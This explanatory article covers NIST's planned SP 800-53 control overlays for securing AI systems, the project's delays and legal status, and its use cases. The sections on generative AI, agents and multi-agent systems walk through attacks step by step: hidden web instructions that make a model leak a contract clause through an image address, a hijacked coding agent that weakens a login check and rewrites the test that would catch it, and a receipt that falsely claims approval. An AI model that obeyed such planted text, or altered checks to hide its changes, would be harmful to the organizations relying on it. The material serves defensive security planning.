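# NIST's SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems

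## How federal security controls, baselines and overlays work

The Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems are cybersecurity guidelines that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed in August 2025. Each overlay would adapt NIST's general catalogue of security safeguards, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, to one way of using or building AI. The five proposed overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, systems of several agents, and AI developers. By early December 2026, NIST had published a concept paper and one annotated outline, but no full draft of an overlay.

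NIST first issued the catalogue in 2005. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act and Circular A-130, a White House budget office policy, require federal agencies to apply a minimum set of the catalogue's safeguards to systems that they or their contractors run. National security systems follow separate rules, and private companies may use the catalogue if they wish. NIST describes the AI overlays as a starting point and does not itself require organizations to use them.

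### The catalogue and its controls

A control is a short statement of something an organization does or builds to protect its systems and the information in them. Some controls are technical, such as encrypting stored data, and others concern people or buildings. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the fifth revision of the catalogue, sorts controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for Access Control, CM for Configuration Management, RA for Risk Assessment, SI for System and Information Integrity, and SR for Supply Chain Risk Management. A number after the code identifies the control. For example, AC-06 is Least Privilege, the rule that users and programs get only the access their tasks need. (It appears as AC-6 in the 2020 text; NIST has since added the zero.) Controls are numbered in the order they entered the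 catalogue, so the numbers do not imply a ranking.

NIST wrote nearly all of the controls without reference to any particular technology, so that the same control can apply to a payroll database, a satellite or a phone. Readers therefore have to work out for themselves what each control means for their own system.

The latest release on NIST's page for the catalogue is 5.2.0, dated 27 August 2025. This minor release added one control (SA-24) and two enhancements, revised another enhancement, and updated some explanatory text and cross-references.

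RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning, shows how a control works. Release 5.2.0 left it alone. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and organizations commonly look for vulnerabilities with software that compares their systems against lists of known flaws. The base control has six parts:

- The organization scans its systems and applications at a set frequency, and again when someone reports a new vulnerability that might affect them.
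- It uses tools that follow shared standards for naming flaws, formatting checklists and measuring a flaw's impact.
- It analyzes the results.
- It fixes genuine vulnerabilities within a set time.
- It shares what it finds with designated staff, so that they can remove similar weaknesses elsewhere.
- It chooses tools that it can readily update with new vulnerabilities.

NIST leaves the scanning frequency and the time limit for repairs blank, and each organization fills them in. It calls these blanks organization-defined parameters. Some accept any value, while others offer a fixed list of options. One agency might scan every three days and allow a month for repairs; another might scan quarterly. The chosen values become part of the control, and assessors judge the system against the completed text. Two organizations can therefore both have RA-05 in place and do very different amounts of scanning.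 NIST warns that when one system relies on a control that somebody else runs, the same identifier does not guarantee adequate protection.

A discussion follows the requirement. For RA-05, it reminds organizations to include networked printers and copiers, suggests ways to analyze custom software, and describes bug bounties, which are payments to outside researchers who report flaws. The discussion is optional guidance for people who implement or assess the control. Anyone adapting a control to AI must therefore choose where to put text about AI, since it has much less force in the discussion than in the requirement.

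RA-05 also has eleven control enhancements, of which NIST has withdrawn three. An enhancement adds to the base control or strengthens it, and an organization cannot select one without the base. RA-05(02) requires the organization to update the list of vulnerabilities it scans for. RA-05(04) requires it to find out what an outsider could learn about the system without breaking in, and to take corrective action. The entry also lists 17 related controls and a set of references.

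### From impact rating to baseline

No system needs every control in the catalogue. An agency chooses its starting controls by assessing how much harm a security failure could do. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004) sets the rules for this assessment and is mandatory for federal agencies. It defines three security objectives: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality fails when information reaches people who should not have it, integrity fails when someone improperly changes or destroys information, and availability fails when people cannot get to the information or the system.

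For each objective, the agency estimates how much harm a failure would cause. The impact is low if the agency expects a failure to have a limited adverse effect on its operations, its assets or individuals, and moderate if it expects a serious effect. The impact is high if it expects a severe or catastrophic effect, such as loss of life or the agency's inability to perform one of its primary functions.

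The arithmetic consists of taking maximums. NIST gives the example of a system for large government purchases that holds two types of information:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive contract information | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Routine administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| Whole system | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

The system's rating in each column is the highest value above it, which NIST calls the high water mark. A second standard, FIPS 200, then sets the overall rating to the highest value in the bottom row, so this is a moderate-impact system. FIPS 200 combines the three ratings into one because the objectives depend on each other. For instance, an attacker who steals an administrator's password can then alter records or shut the system down.

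This procedure does not depend on the technology involved. FIPS 199 rates types of information and, as a deliberate simplification, assumes that those ratings also cover the programs that process it. A credit-scoring model and a spreadsheet holding the same loan records would therefore tend to get the same rating, unless the agency counts the model itself as another type of information.

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), numbered SP 800-53B, turns the rating into a list of controls. It contains three security baselines, for low, moderate and high impact, and a separate privacy baseline that applies at every level. For RA-05 the security baselines look like this:

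| Control or enhancement | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-05 (base control) | yes | yes | yes |
| RA-05(02) Update vulnerabilities to be scanned | yes | yes | yes |
| RA-05(11) Public disclosure program | yes | yes | yes |
| RA-05(05) Privileged access for scanning | no | yes | yes |
| RA-05(04) Discoverable information | no | no | yes |

The remaining four enhancements are in no baseline, so an organization that wants them has to add them. The low-impact baseline also leaves out some familiar protections, such as AC-06 (Least Privilege), which starts at moderate impact.

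NIST's baselines have a stated assumption that the typical system is general-purpose and networked, has several users, and holds information that stays useful for days or weeks. NIST did not design the baselines to protect against insiders or advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-resourced attackers who pursue a target over a long time. An organization that faces either will probably need more controls than its baseline contains.

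### Tailoring the baseline and assessing the result

Tailoring is the process of adapting a baseline to the actual system. NIST lists six activities and allows for others:

- Designating common controls. If one office scans every system in an agency, each system can inherit that part of RA-05 and need not repeat it.
- Applying scoping considerations. A rule about wireless connections has no use in a system without any.
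- Selecting compensating controls. A small office that cannot split sensitive duties between several people might audit their work more often.
- Assigning parameter values, such as the scanning frequency in RA-05.
- Supplementing the baseline with further controls or enhancements. RA-05(08), for example, has staff search old logs for signs that somebody has already exploited a newly found flaw.
- Providing specification information, meaning extra detail on how to implement a control, without changing its original wording or intent.

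An agency may not use this flexibility to drop a control that a law or policy requires. It has to account for every control in the baseline, and the system's security plan must give the reason for each one it removes. A responsible official then approves the plan.

SP 800-53A, the companion publication, provides a method and a set of procedures for verifying that controls are in place, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired results (NIST, 2022). *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, a third-party set of notes on the publication, lists three methods, which are examine, interview and test. For RA-05, an assessor might read recent scan reports, ask the staff who handle them about their work, and put a known flaw on a test machine to see whether the scanner finds it. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations*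 (2021), the draft of the current edition, also treats the results as a sign of how well the organization manages risk in general.

Assessors have traditionally marked each control as a pass or a fail. NIST sees a drawback in this, since one failed control may do little damage if others serve the same purpose. It suggests that organizations also assess capabilities, which are groups of controls with a shared purpose, such as secure remote login.

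Assessors check a system against the completed text of its controls. If nobody has specified what vulnerability scanning means for a machine learning model, a system could plausibly pass RA-05 based on scans of its servers and databases, even if its model was never examined. NIST's annotated outline for predictive AI includes an AI version of RA-05.

### What an overlay is

An overlay is a published set of tailored controls that many organizations can share, so that each doesn't have to tailor the catalogue from scratch. It can cover a technology, an industry, a type of mission, an operating environment or a particular threat. One of NIST's examples is the overlay in SP 800-82 for industrial control systems, the computers that run power plants and factories. Organizations use ordinary tailoring, rather than an overlay, for a single system.

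Under NIST's *Overlay Overview*, any stakeholder or community of interest can write an overlay, and overlays can appear in government policies, industry standards or guidance for one sector. NIST runs a repository where people can share theirs. NIST cautions that widely different overlays on the same topic may do more harm than good, and it recommends that communities write them together.

An overlay can either modify a baseline or stand alone. In the first case, the user starts with the low, moderate or high baseline, and the overlay adds, removes or changes controls. A stand-alone overlay consists of controls that its writers chose directly from the catalogue. According to NIST, stand-alone overlays often deal with very specific circumstances, such as protecting classified information. To use an overlay that modifies a baseline, the user must already have rated the system and know which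 baseline applies. Such an overlay may look thin if it lists few changes, even though the baseline provides most of the protection.

Overlay writers can tailor an individual control in most of the ways a single organization can. They can fill in its parameters, rewrite its discussion for their technology, recommend compensating controls, or extend its requirements. In its outline for overlays, NIST suggests that they justify their choices, state which version of SP 800-53 they used, and give criteria for deciding whether the overlay applies. They can also advise on conflicts between overlays that apply to the same system. The system owner may still have to tailor the result, since an overlay is written for a class of systems and cannot cover the details of each.

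### AI systems and the attacks on them

NIST's reasons for applying these controls and overlays to AI are largely practical. According to *COSAiS Use Cases* (COSAiS was the project's short name until October 2026), the security of an AI system is closely tied to that of the computers and networks it runs on, and many organizations already have SP 800-53 controls and processes to assess them. In *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, a public presentation of the project, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) expected the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for any software.

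The project distinguishes several kinds of AI. Predictive AI analyzes past data to forecast outcomes or classify cases, for example when a bank decides on a loan or an employer sorts résumés. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a user's request, called the prompt. Many generative systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt so the model can use information that was not in its training data. AI agents plan and take actions towards a goal with limited human supervision, and in a multi-agent system several agents coordinate their work.

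All of these differ from ordinary software in where their behavior comes from. Programmers write the rules of a conventional program, and other programmers can read them. A model's behavior depends on numerical parameters, often billions of them, which a training process derives from data. (These are unrelated to the organization-defined parameters in a control.) Nobody can reliably tell from the numbers how the model will respond to every input. An attacker can exploit this at several points.

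Data poisoning happens before or during training, when an attacker plants or alters examples so that the model learns something false. In model poisoning, the attacker corrupts the model itself. Pillitteri and Vassilev list incorrect behavior, bias, poor performance and hidden backdoors among the possible effects. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input.

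Other attacks need no access to the training process. In evasion, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model misjudges it, such as by altering a malicious file until a detector classifies it as harmless. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in the text a generative model reads to make the model depart from what its operator intended. The attacker can type the instructions in directly or hide them in a web page or document. The second method, called indirect prompt injection, is a particular concern for agents and systems with retrieval, which can read such material. In extraction, the attacker recovers confidential training data, or enough information to copy the model, often by sending the model many questions and studying the answers.

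Existing controls help with some of this. Least privilege limits who can alter a model and how much damage an agent can do after a prompt injection. Integrity checks (SI-07) can detect changes to a model file after the organization approved it. They will not detect training data that was poisoned before approval, because the file has not changed since. Access controls may not stop extraction, because the attacker may be a legitimate user asking permitted questions. A scanner that checks software versions against a list of known flaws cannot detect a weakness in what a model has learned. The remedy for such a weakness is often to retrain the model, which can change its behavior in other ways.

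Pillitteri and Vassilev call for guidance on data provenance (records of where data came from), on monitoring models after deployment, and on updating, retraining and retiring them securely. Their presentation also lists drift as a challenge. A model's accuracy can decline as real-world conditions diverge from its training data, so a satisfactory assessment can go out of date even if the system's configuration hasn't changed.

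The 2020 catalogue already mentions one of these problems. RA-03(04) covers automated analytics for predicting security risks. In the accompanying discussion, NIST notes that sophisticated attackers might retrain the machine learning to classify malicious activity as benign, and advises human monitoring alongside the model. The text of the enhancement does not require this monitoring.

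## What NIST has proposed and how far it has got

NIST began adapting its controls to AI after a workshop that its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence hosted on 3 April 2025 to discuss plans for a separate set of documents called AI profiles. A NIST profile sets out the cybersecurity outcomes that matter most to a group of organizations and mostly leaves open how to achieve them.

*Cybersecurity and AI*, a NIST blog post by Victoria Pillitteri, describes the outcome of the workshop. Pillitteri leads the team that writes NIST's risk management guidance for federal agencies. She reports strong demand from agencies and companies for practical instructions to go with the profile, along with advice to build on existing guidance. NIST therefore decided to adapt SP 800-53, which many of these organizations already used.

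On 17 June 2025, the NIST researcher Martin Stanley told a Washington audience that NIST would release an overlay "over the next six months to a year", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST to Release New AI Cybersecurity Guidance as Federal Use Expands* (2025). He spoke of a single overlay, but by August NIST was proposing overlays for five uses of AI.

### The concept paper

NIST (2025) released the concept paper and a proposed plan of action on 14 August 2025 and asked for comments on both. The paper describes the five uses of AI and sets out the next steps. NIST also opened a Slack channel where anyone could discuss the work with the staff in charge of it.

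The concept paper only proposes what to write, so an organization could not use it to secure a system. The trade publication DHInsights called it "only an early blueprint" in *NIST retrofits cybersecurity playbook for AI age* (2025). NIST has since changed some of the plan. For example, the paper proposed four scenarios for predictive AI, but the annotated outline of January 2026 has two.

In September 2025, Pillitteri and Vassilev presented the project in a public webinar. They used model poisoning as a sample risk and listed existing controls that might reduce it, but labeled the example "notional". Colleagues responsible for NIST's other AI work also took part, because NIST was preparing several documents on AI security at the same time.

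### NIST's case for building on SP 800-53

NIST considers AI systems to be mostly software, so they need many of the same controls as any other program. It wants each overlay to contain only the controls that address AI-specific risks and need special implementation for AI. The overlays should therefore be fairly short, and organizations would still need their other controls for ordinary protection, such as backups and staff training.

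NIST also argues for building on the SP 800-53 controls because many organizations already use them. Pillitteri and Vassilev add that assessors can keep using SP 800-53A, the companion guide to checking controls. They say this remedies a common weakness of AI security guidelines, which are often so general that two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same system.

These arguments are mostly about adoption. They give good reason to expect that a federal agency could adopt an overlay faster than a new framework, but they are not evidence that the controls would stop attacks on a model. The benefit for assessment also depends on how NIST writes the overlays, because existing assessment methods will cover the model only if a control's text or parameters address it. A private company that has never used SP 800-53 gains little from other organizations' familiarity with it.

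According to Pillitteri's post, NIST planned separate overlays for different kinds of AI because many organizations will use AI without developing it, and a single document would burden them with controls meant for developers. A company that buys a résumé-screening tool could use the overlay for predictive AI and ignore the rest. A company with several kinds of AI could combine overlays.

The overlays have a narrower purpose than two related NIST documents:

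- The AI Risk Management Framework helps organizations consider the trustworthiness of AI in general when they design, develop, use and evaluate it.
- The Cyber AI Profile helps organizations set priorities among cybersecurity outcomes, both for protecting AI systems and for dealing with AI as a tool of attackers and defenders.

An overlay would instead name particular controls and explain how to apply them to one kind of AI system. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* on 16 December 2025. The profile has reached public comment, although in June Stanley had described it as the longer-term project of the two.

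### The planned series

On 8 January 2026, NIST released the annotated outline for the predictive AI overlay. It wanted a text to discuss on 14 January at its second Cyber AI Profile workshop, where the overlays were also on the agenda. It asked for comments by 13 February so that it could consider them for the first full draft.

The outline has some worked examples of controls, but several of its sections are placeholders, and NIST warns that its list of controls is incomplete. It is also the first document in which NIST (2026) sets out the overlays as a numbered series. They would appear as NIST Interagency Reports, abbreviated NISTIR, in this order:

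| Report | Subject |
|---|---|
| NISTIR 8605 | Introduction to the series and the method behind it |
| NISTIR 8605A | Predictive AI, for organizations that use or fine-tune it |
| NISTIR 8605B | Generative AI, for organizations that use or adapt it |
| NISTIR 8605C | AI development, for the companies that build models |
| NISTIR 8605D | AI agents, for organizations that use one or several together |

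The five uses of AI in the concept paper have become four volumes, because single agents and multi-agent systems now share one. NISTIR 8605 itself would contain material that applies to all four volumes, including an introduction to SP 800-53 and NIST's assumptions about an organization's existing security, but would not be an overlay. One of those assumptions is that the organization has already implemented the moderate baseline, although NIST says it may revise this.

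NIST plans to release the volumes one at a time and revise earlier drafts to reflect later ones. This should get some guidance out sooner, but an organization that acts on the first draft may have to redo part of the work. Once the series is final, NIST intends to publish the overlays in several data formats through its online reference tool so that organizations can load the controls into their compliance software.

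### Promised dates and results

NIST has given several dates for the first draft and has so far missed all of them. Some refer to the US government's fiscal year. Fiscal 2026 ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026, so its third quarter was April to June 2026.

In 2025, NIST aimed to release a first public draft in early fiscal 2026 and planned a workshop for the first quarter. It held the workshop two weeks after that quarter ended, with the annotated outline instead of a draft. In the outline, NIST promised drafts of both NISTIR 8605 and NISTIR 8605A by the third quarter.

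Pillitteri gave new dates in May 2026, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*. She expected the draft for predictive AI in the summer and the one for agents in late summer or early fall. She said the Trump administration's priority was speed and "everything does have to move faster". NIST would issue each draft quickly and improve it later, because organizations were already adopting AI.

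| Date of promise | What NIST or its staff promised | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | An overlay within six months to a year | No overlay |
| 2025 | First public draft in early fiscal 2026 | Annotated outline in January 2026, no draft |
| 2025 | Workshop by the end of December 2025 | Held on 14 January 2026 |
| January 2026 | Drafts of NISTIR 8605 and 8605A by the end of June 2026 | No draft of either |
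| May 2026 | Draft for predictive AI in summer 2026 | No draft |
| May 2026 | Draft for agents by early fall 2026 | No draft |
| January and May 2026 | Final versions in 2027 or by 2027 | Not yet due |

On 2 December 2026, the project's official page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed the concept paper and the annotated outline but no draft of NISTIR 8605 or 8605A, and there was no sign of one elsewhere. The first draft was then five months behind the January timetable, or 14 months late measured from the start of fiscal 2026.

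The May dates also imply that NIST changed the order of the volumes. In January, the volume on agents was to come last. By May, Pillitteri expected it soon after the one for predictive AI, and the article gives no date for the volumes on generative AI or for developers. NIST may have moved the agent volume forward because organizations were adopting agents so quickly, but it has not published a revised order.

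The project page gives no reason for the delays. NIST's January timetable made the final versions depend on "available resources", and in May Pillitteri said the Cyber AI Profile still needed the agency's approval. A shortage of staff or a slow approval could also have held up the overlays, but this is a guess, because neither remark was about the missing drafts.

NIST continued its other work on AI security. In October 2026, it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. They cover, among other things, monitoring agents, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government.

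These practices concern incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits without instructions from anyone. That definition excludes a typical prompt injection, in which an attacker tells the agent what to do. Such attacks would be a central subject of an overlay for agents, so these practices do not fill the gap that the overlays were meant to close.

In November, NIST also published a report on a workshop about AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says that more than 400 people attended the event on 14 May, so NIST produced the report in less than six months. A workshop report is much easier to produce than an overlay, because it records what people said and does not have to specify which controls to use.

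NIST planned to choose controls for the overlays with the help of its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which gives each attack a code. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them. Comments are open until 18 December. The index should help NIST write the agent overlay, but the attack codes in the annotated outline come from the 2025 edition and may need updating.

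Final versions in 2027 are still possible, but the schedule has become tight. More than 15 months after the concept paper, NIST has not published a first draft of any of the five reports, and each will need a comment period. NIST allowed about six weeks each for the Cyber AI Profile and the new taxonomy, and periods of that length would fit easily into 2027, especially if they overlap. The larger uncertainty is how long NIST will need to write and revise the drafts.

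### The change of name

On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS).

The reason was an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September. The law firm Wiley Rein summarizes it in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The order tells executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in new websites, reports and policy documents, among other things, as far as the law permits. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old terms.

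The order uses "super intelligence" much more broadly than the many writers who use the term for a future AI that far exceeds human abilities. According to Wiley Rein, the order's term includes everything under the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A program that predicts when a pump will fail therefore counts as super intelligence.

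The project still covers the same five uses under its new name. NIST has replaced "AI" with "SI" in its list of them but left its earlier documents unchanged, so anyone looking for the overlays will need to search under both names for some time. The titles in the NISTIR 8605 series all contain "Securing AI Systems", so NIST will presumably change them when it publishes the drafts.

The order could have a larger effect later, because it tells the president's science adviser to propose wording for a law defining SI. Wiley Rein also warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance programs. A company that must show compliance with both an overlay and a foreign standard might have to explain that the two cover the same systems.

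### What force the overlays would have

NIST intends the overlays to be voluntary and says organizations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them. Other bodies could still make an overlay mandatory, and some of its contents will overlap with duties that federal agencies already have.

Federal security law covers an agency's AI systems, so the SP 800-53 baselines already apply to them. Under AC-06 (Least Privilege), for instance, an agency must limit access to a moderate-impact AI system. An overlay would add advice on how to apply this control to a model and the software around it. The agency could ignore that advice and still meet the requirement.

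An agency can also bind itself to an overlay by including its controls in a system's security plan. Once the responsible official approves the plan, assessors will check the system against those controls. This requires no new law or policy and could happen as soon as an agency found a draft useful, so it would probably be the first way an overlay gained any force.

Requiring all federal agencies to use the overlays would take a further decision. Federal law allows the Secretary of Commerce to make some NIST standards compulsory for agencies, and FIPS 199, the standard for rating a system's impact, is one of them. Interagency reports do not have that status. The White House budget office could order agencies to use the overlays, much as its Circular A-130 requires them to use SP 800-53, but no overlay is finished yet.

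CISA could also impose the overlays through a binding operational directive, which civilian agencies must follow. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave CISA 30 days to issue such directives to speed up the defense of civilian systems. It gave the officials in charge of military and national security systems the same deadline to act. The order does not mention the overlays or SP 800-53, so imposing them by directive would be CISA's own choice.

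The same order sets up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine the most capable models before release, and it states that this part does not authorize compulsory licensing. A federal rule requiring all developers to follow an overlay therefore looks unlikely under the present administration. The government has more influence over developers as their customer.

One way to use that influence is through FedRAMP, the federal program that assesses the security of cloud services for agencies. FedRAMP has based its requirements on the SP 800-53 baselines, so companies that host AI models for agencies may already have to meet many of the underlying controls. If FedRAMP added an overlay to its requirements, these companies would have to comply with it to keep selling to agencies. This is speculation, and NIST does not mention FedRAMP on the project page.

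The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 already directs the Pentagon to create a framework for assessing the security of the AI it buys, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026). The firm expects the Pentagon to consider NIST's guidance on AI when it writes the framework, since the Pentagon has often made contractors follow NIST's cybersecurity standards. The firm does not identify anything in the act that requires the Pentagon to consider that guidance.

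Such a step has a clear precedent. NIST's SP 800-171 contains requirements for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' own systems, and many defense suppliers have to follow it because the Pentagon wrote it into their contracts. An overlay could become binding on AI suppliers in the same way, even if NIST still called it voluntary. The delays make this harder because the Pentagon may have to finish its framework before there is an overlay to cite.

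Private companies could also make the overlays binding by contract. A bank buying an AI system, for example, might require the seller to follow the overlay for developers. Referring to a draft in such a contract would be risky because NIST plans to revise its drafts as the series goes on, so the parties would at least need to specify the version.

An overlay might also matter in court even if no contract requires it. Crowell & Moring suggest that regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for reasonable security. They do not say this of the overlays, but specific controls might be easier to hold against a company than the Profile's general outcomes. A company that never had the moderate baseline in place could answer that NIST wrote the overlay for organizations that already did.

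## The five uses of AI the overlays would cover

Four of the five proposed overlays are for organizations that use AI, and the fifth is for companies that develop it. In all five, NIST wants to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. According to the government technology site MeriTalk, this includes protecting the models, related assets and their output. The components NIST lists as needing protection include training and test data, configuration settings and model weights (a model's numerical parameters).

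NIST's descriptions of most of the uses are short, but they show which systems each overlay would cover and where the risks differ.

### Generative AI

In the scenario Pillitteri and Vassilev presented for this overlay, employees use a large language model (LLM), a generative model that works with text, for internal tasks such as summarizing documents or analyzing data. The scenario doesn't cover public chatbots, although anyone on the internet could attack them. NIST has built its own chatbot with retrieval-augmented generation and published a draft report on the technology for other organizations that might want one.

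The scenario has six variants. The organization either runs the model on its own computers (on-premises) or uses one that another company hosts. In either case, the software retrieves passages from the organization's documents, the web, or both.

Pillitteri and Vassilev listed 13 sample risks for the scenario as a whole, without dividing them among the variants. To see how the risks differ, consider a manufacturer whose purchasing staff use an assistant to answer questions about suppliers:

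| Source of the passages | The manufacturer hosts the model | Another company hosts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Its own contracts | Staff may see contracts they have no right to read | The host also receives the questions and the contract passages |
| Contracts and the web | A hostile web page can influence a model that has confidential text in its prompt | The same attack can work, and the host receives the confidential text |
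| The web only | A hostile page can make the answers wrong, but the prompt contains no contracts to steal | The host also learns what the staff are asking about |

In an example of the first row, a buyer asks about delivery terms, and the software finds a relevant passage in a contract that only the legal department may read. Once the passage is in the prompt, nobody can rely on the model to keep it from the buyer. The software therefore has to check the buyer's permissions before it retrieves anything.

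Hosting the model on-premises keeps the contracts on the manufacturer's own network, but the manufacturer must then verify that the model file it downloaded is genuine, limit who can replace it, and patch the software that runs it. An outside host would do these jobs, though the manufacturer could do little to check them. The manufacturer would also have to rely on its contract with the host to govern how long the host keeps the prompts, whether it trains on them, and whether it gives notice before changing the model.

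The mixed arrangement allows an attack that neither source allows alone:

1. A buyer asks whether a supplier's current prices match its contract.
2. The software adds the contract's price clause and a page from the supplier's website to the prompt.
3. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the page. It tells the model to include an image in its answer and to put the price clause in the image's web address.
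4. The model obeys. When the buyer's browser loads the image, it sends the clause to the attacker's server.

The attack requires the assistant to use both the contracts, which supply the price clause, and the web, where the attacker plants the instruction. Blocking images from unknown sites would stop this version of the attack, but moving the model on-premises would not, because the clause leaves through the buyer's browser.

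Local documents are not always safe, however. A supplier could hide the same instruction in a quotation and email it to the manufacturer, whose staff might then file it with the contracts. An overlay with weaker controls for local data would miss this route. Distinguishing text by who wrote it would probably work better than distinguishing it by where the organization stores it.

Some of the 13 risks hardly depend on the variant. An attacker may have poisoned the training data or planted a backdoor before the manufacturer or its host obtained the model. Membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, also concerns the model rather than the documents the software retrieves.

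### Predictive AI

The overlay for predictive AI is for organizations that automate decisions, fully or in part. Abaya, in a summary of the concept paper for the IT company Pellera Technologies, lists the four original scenarios:

| Input data | On-premises model | Third-party model |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Deciding on credit applications | Automating a business process |
| Public-facing | Sorting résumés for hiring | Identifying possible malicious activity |

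Public-facing data comes from outsiders, who can shape it to get the result they want. A job applicant, for instance, might fill a résumé with terms that the model rates highly. An attacker would usually need access to the organization's records to tamper with proprietary data.

The January 2026 outline has two scenarios, predicting equipment failures and screening job candidates. Each covers training, deployment and maintenance. Maintenance matters because organizations often retrain these models on recent data, which gives an attacker another chance to poison them.

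### Single agents

Abaya describes two scenarios that the concept paper gives for organizations using a single agent. The first is an enterprise copilot, which can access an employee's emails, files and calendar, as well as company systems such as customer records. It can also act for the employee, for example by creating a calendar entry or sending a request to the IT department.

The second is a coding assistant, which works on the company's software. Its permissions are useful for programming, but an attacker who takes control of the agent through prompt injection could misuse each of them:

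- The agent can read and edit the company's code. An attacker could have it insert a weakness or copy out passwords that somebody left there.
- It can write and run tests. Running a test means running code, so the agent can do whatever the test machine allows.
- It can browse internal and public websites, where it may come across hidden instructions.
- It can submit changes to the code and help to deploy them, which gives an attacker a route to the software that customers use.

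Suppose a coding agent looks up an error message and opens a page with a hidden instruction to weaken the login check. It edits the code, rewrites the test that would have caught the change, and submits the result. If the agent can also approve and deploy its own changes, the weakened check can go live without anyone seeing it. If a programmer has to approve the changes, the attack works only if the programmer misses the weakness. A document assistant, by comparison, can mislead an employee but usually cannot act on its own answer.

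Abaya expects the overlay to focus on access control, separation of duties, change management, monitoring and ways to undo an agent's actions. Those controls would suit this example, but NIST has not yet published a list of controls for agents.

AC-06 (Least Privilege) is harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program. A payroll program needs the same files every month, so an administrator can list them. A coding assistant chooses its own steps, so nobody knows in advance exactly which files a task will require. It will fail at some tasks if its permissions are narrow, but broadening them lets it do more damage. A company could grant access for one task at a time and withdraw it afterwards, but a person or program would have to decide what each task needs.

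The tools are another source of risk. Many agents connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to outside software and data. An agent typically reads a description of each tool to learn what it does. A dishonest supplier could put instructions for the agent in that description, so the company needs to check the tools as well as the model.

The coding assistant also needs an identity to sign in to the company's systems. The simplest method is to let it use a programmer's account. It then has all of that programmer's permissions, and its actions are logged under the programmer's name. If a file is deleted, investigators may be unable to tell whether the assistant or the programmer did it. Security specialists call this a loss of non-repudiation, meaning the company can no longer prove who took an action.

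Giving the agent its own account fixes the logs, but the company still needs to know which employee the agent was working for. A better record would show that a particular agent acted for a particular programmer, with permission to change one project until the end of the day. SP 800-53 already has controls for identifying users (IA-02), identifying services (IA-09) and non-repudiation (AU-10). An overlay could explain how to combine them for an agent acting for someone.

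NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works with companies to test commercial AI, runs tests in which it tries to hijack agents. It has also asked the public for information about agent security, and the responses will inform the agent overlay, according to NIST's slides *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (May 2026).

### Multi-agent systems

In September 2025, DHInsights described multi-agent systems as still early in adoption. Abaya gives the concept paper's example of a system that reimburses employees' expenses. Its agents extract data from receipts and forms, check claims against company policy, and send approved claims for payment.

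Suppose a different agent does each of these jobs, and an employee submits a receipt with hidden text stating that a manager has already approved an exception. The first agent copies this into its summary of the claim. The second agent never sees the receipt. It receives the summary from another agent inside the system, accepts the exception and passes the claim on for payment. Digital signatures on the messages would prove that the first agent had sent the summary, but not that the summary was true.

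One partial remedy is for each agent to mark which parts of a message came from outside, so that the next agent can treat them with suspicion. Another is to look up important facts at their source. Here, the second agent could search the company's approval records for the exception.

Companies often separate duties so that one dishonest employee cannot both submit and approve a payment. Splitting the work among three agents may provide less protection than splitting it among employees, because text that deceives one agent could well deceive the others if all three run on the same model. The company might need a conventional program or a person to make one of the checks.

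Agents also delegate work to each other. If one agent asks a second to do part of a task, and the second asks a third, the third needs permission to act. It's safer for each agent to pass on only the permissions the next job needs. Passing on the first agent's full permissions is easier, but then a weakness in any of the three exposes everything the first can reach. The system that receives the final request would also have to check the whole chain back to the employee who started it. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, notes that NIST treats such chains as an open question.

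In guidance reported by Enterprise Security Tech, CISA and partner agencies warn that a compromised agent with excessive permissions could approve payments while its actions look legitimate in the audit logs. They recommend giving every agent a distinct identity and tightly limited privileges.

NIST's later decision to cover single agents and multi-agent systems in one volume seems sensible. A multi-agent system has all the risks of its individual agents, and many products don't clearly belong to either group. Some coding assistants, for example, now start other agents to handle parts of a large task. With two overlays, a company might have had to switch from one to the other because of a software update.

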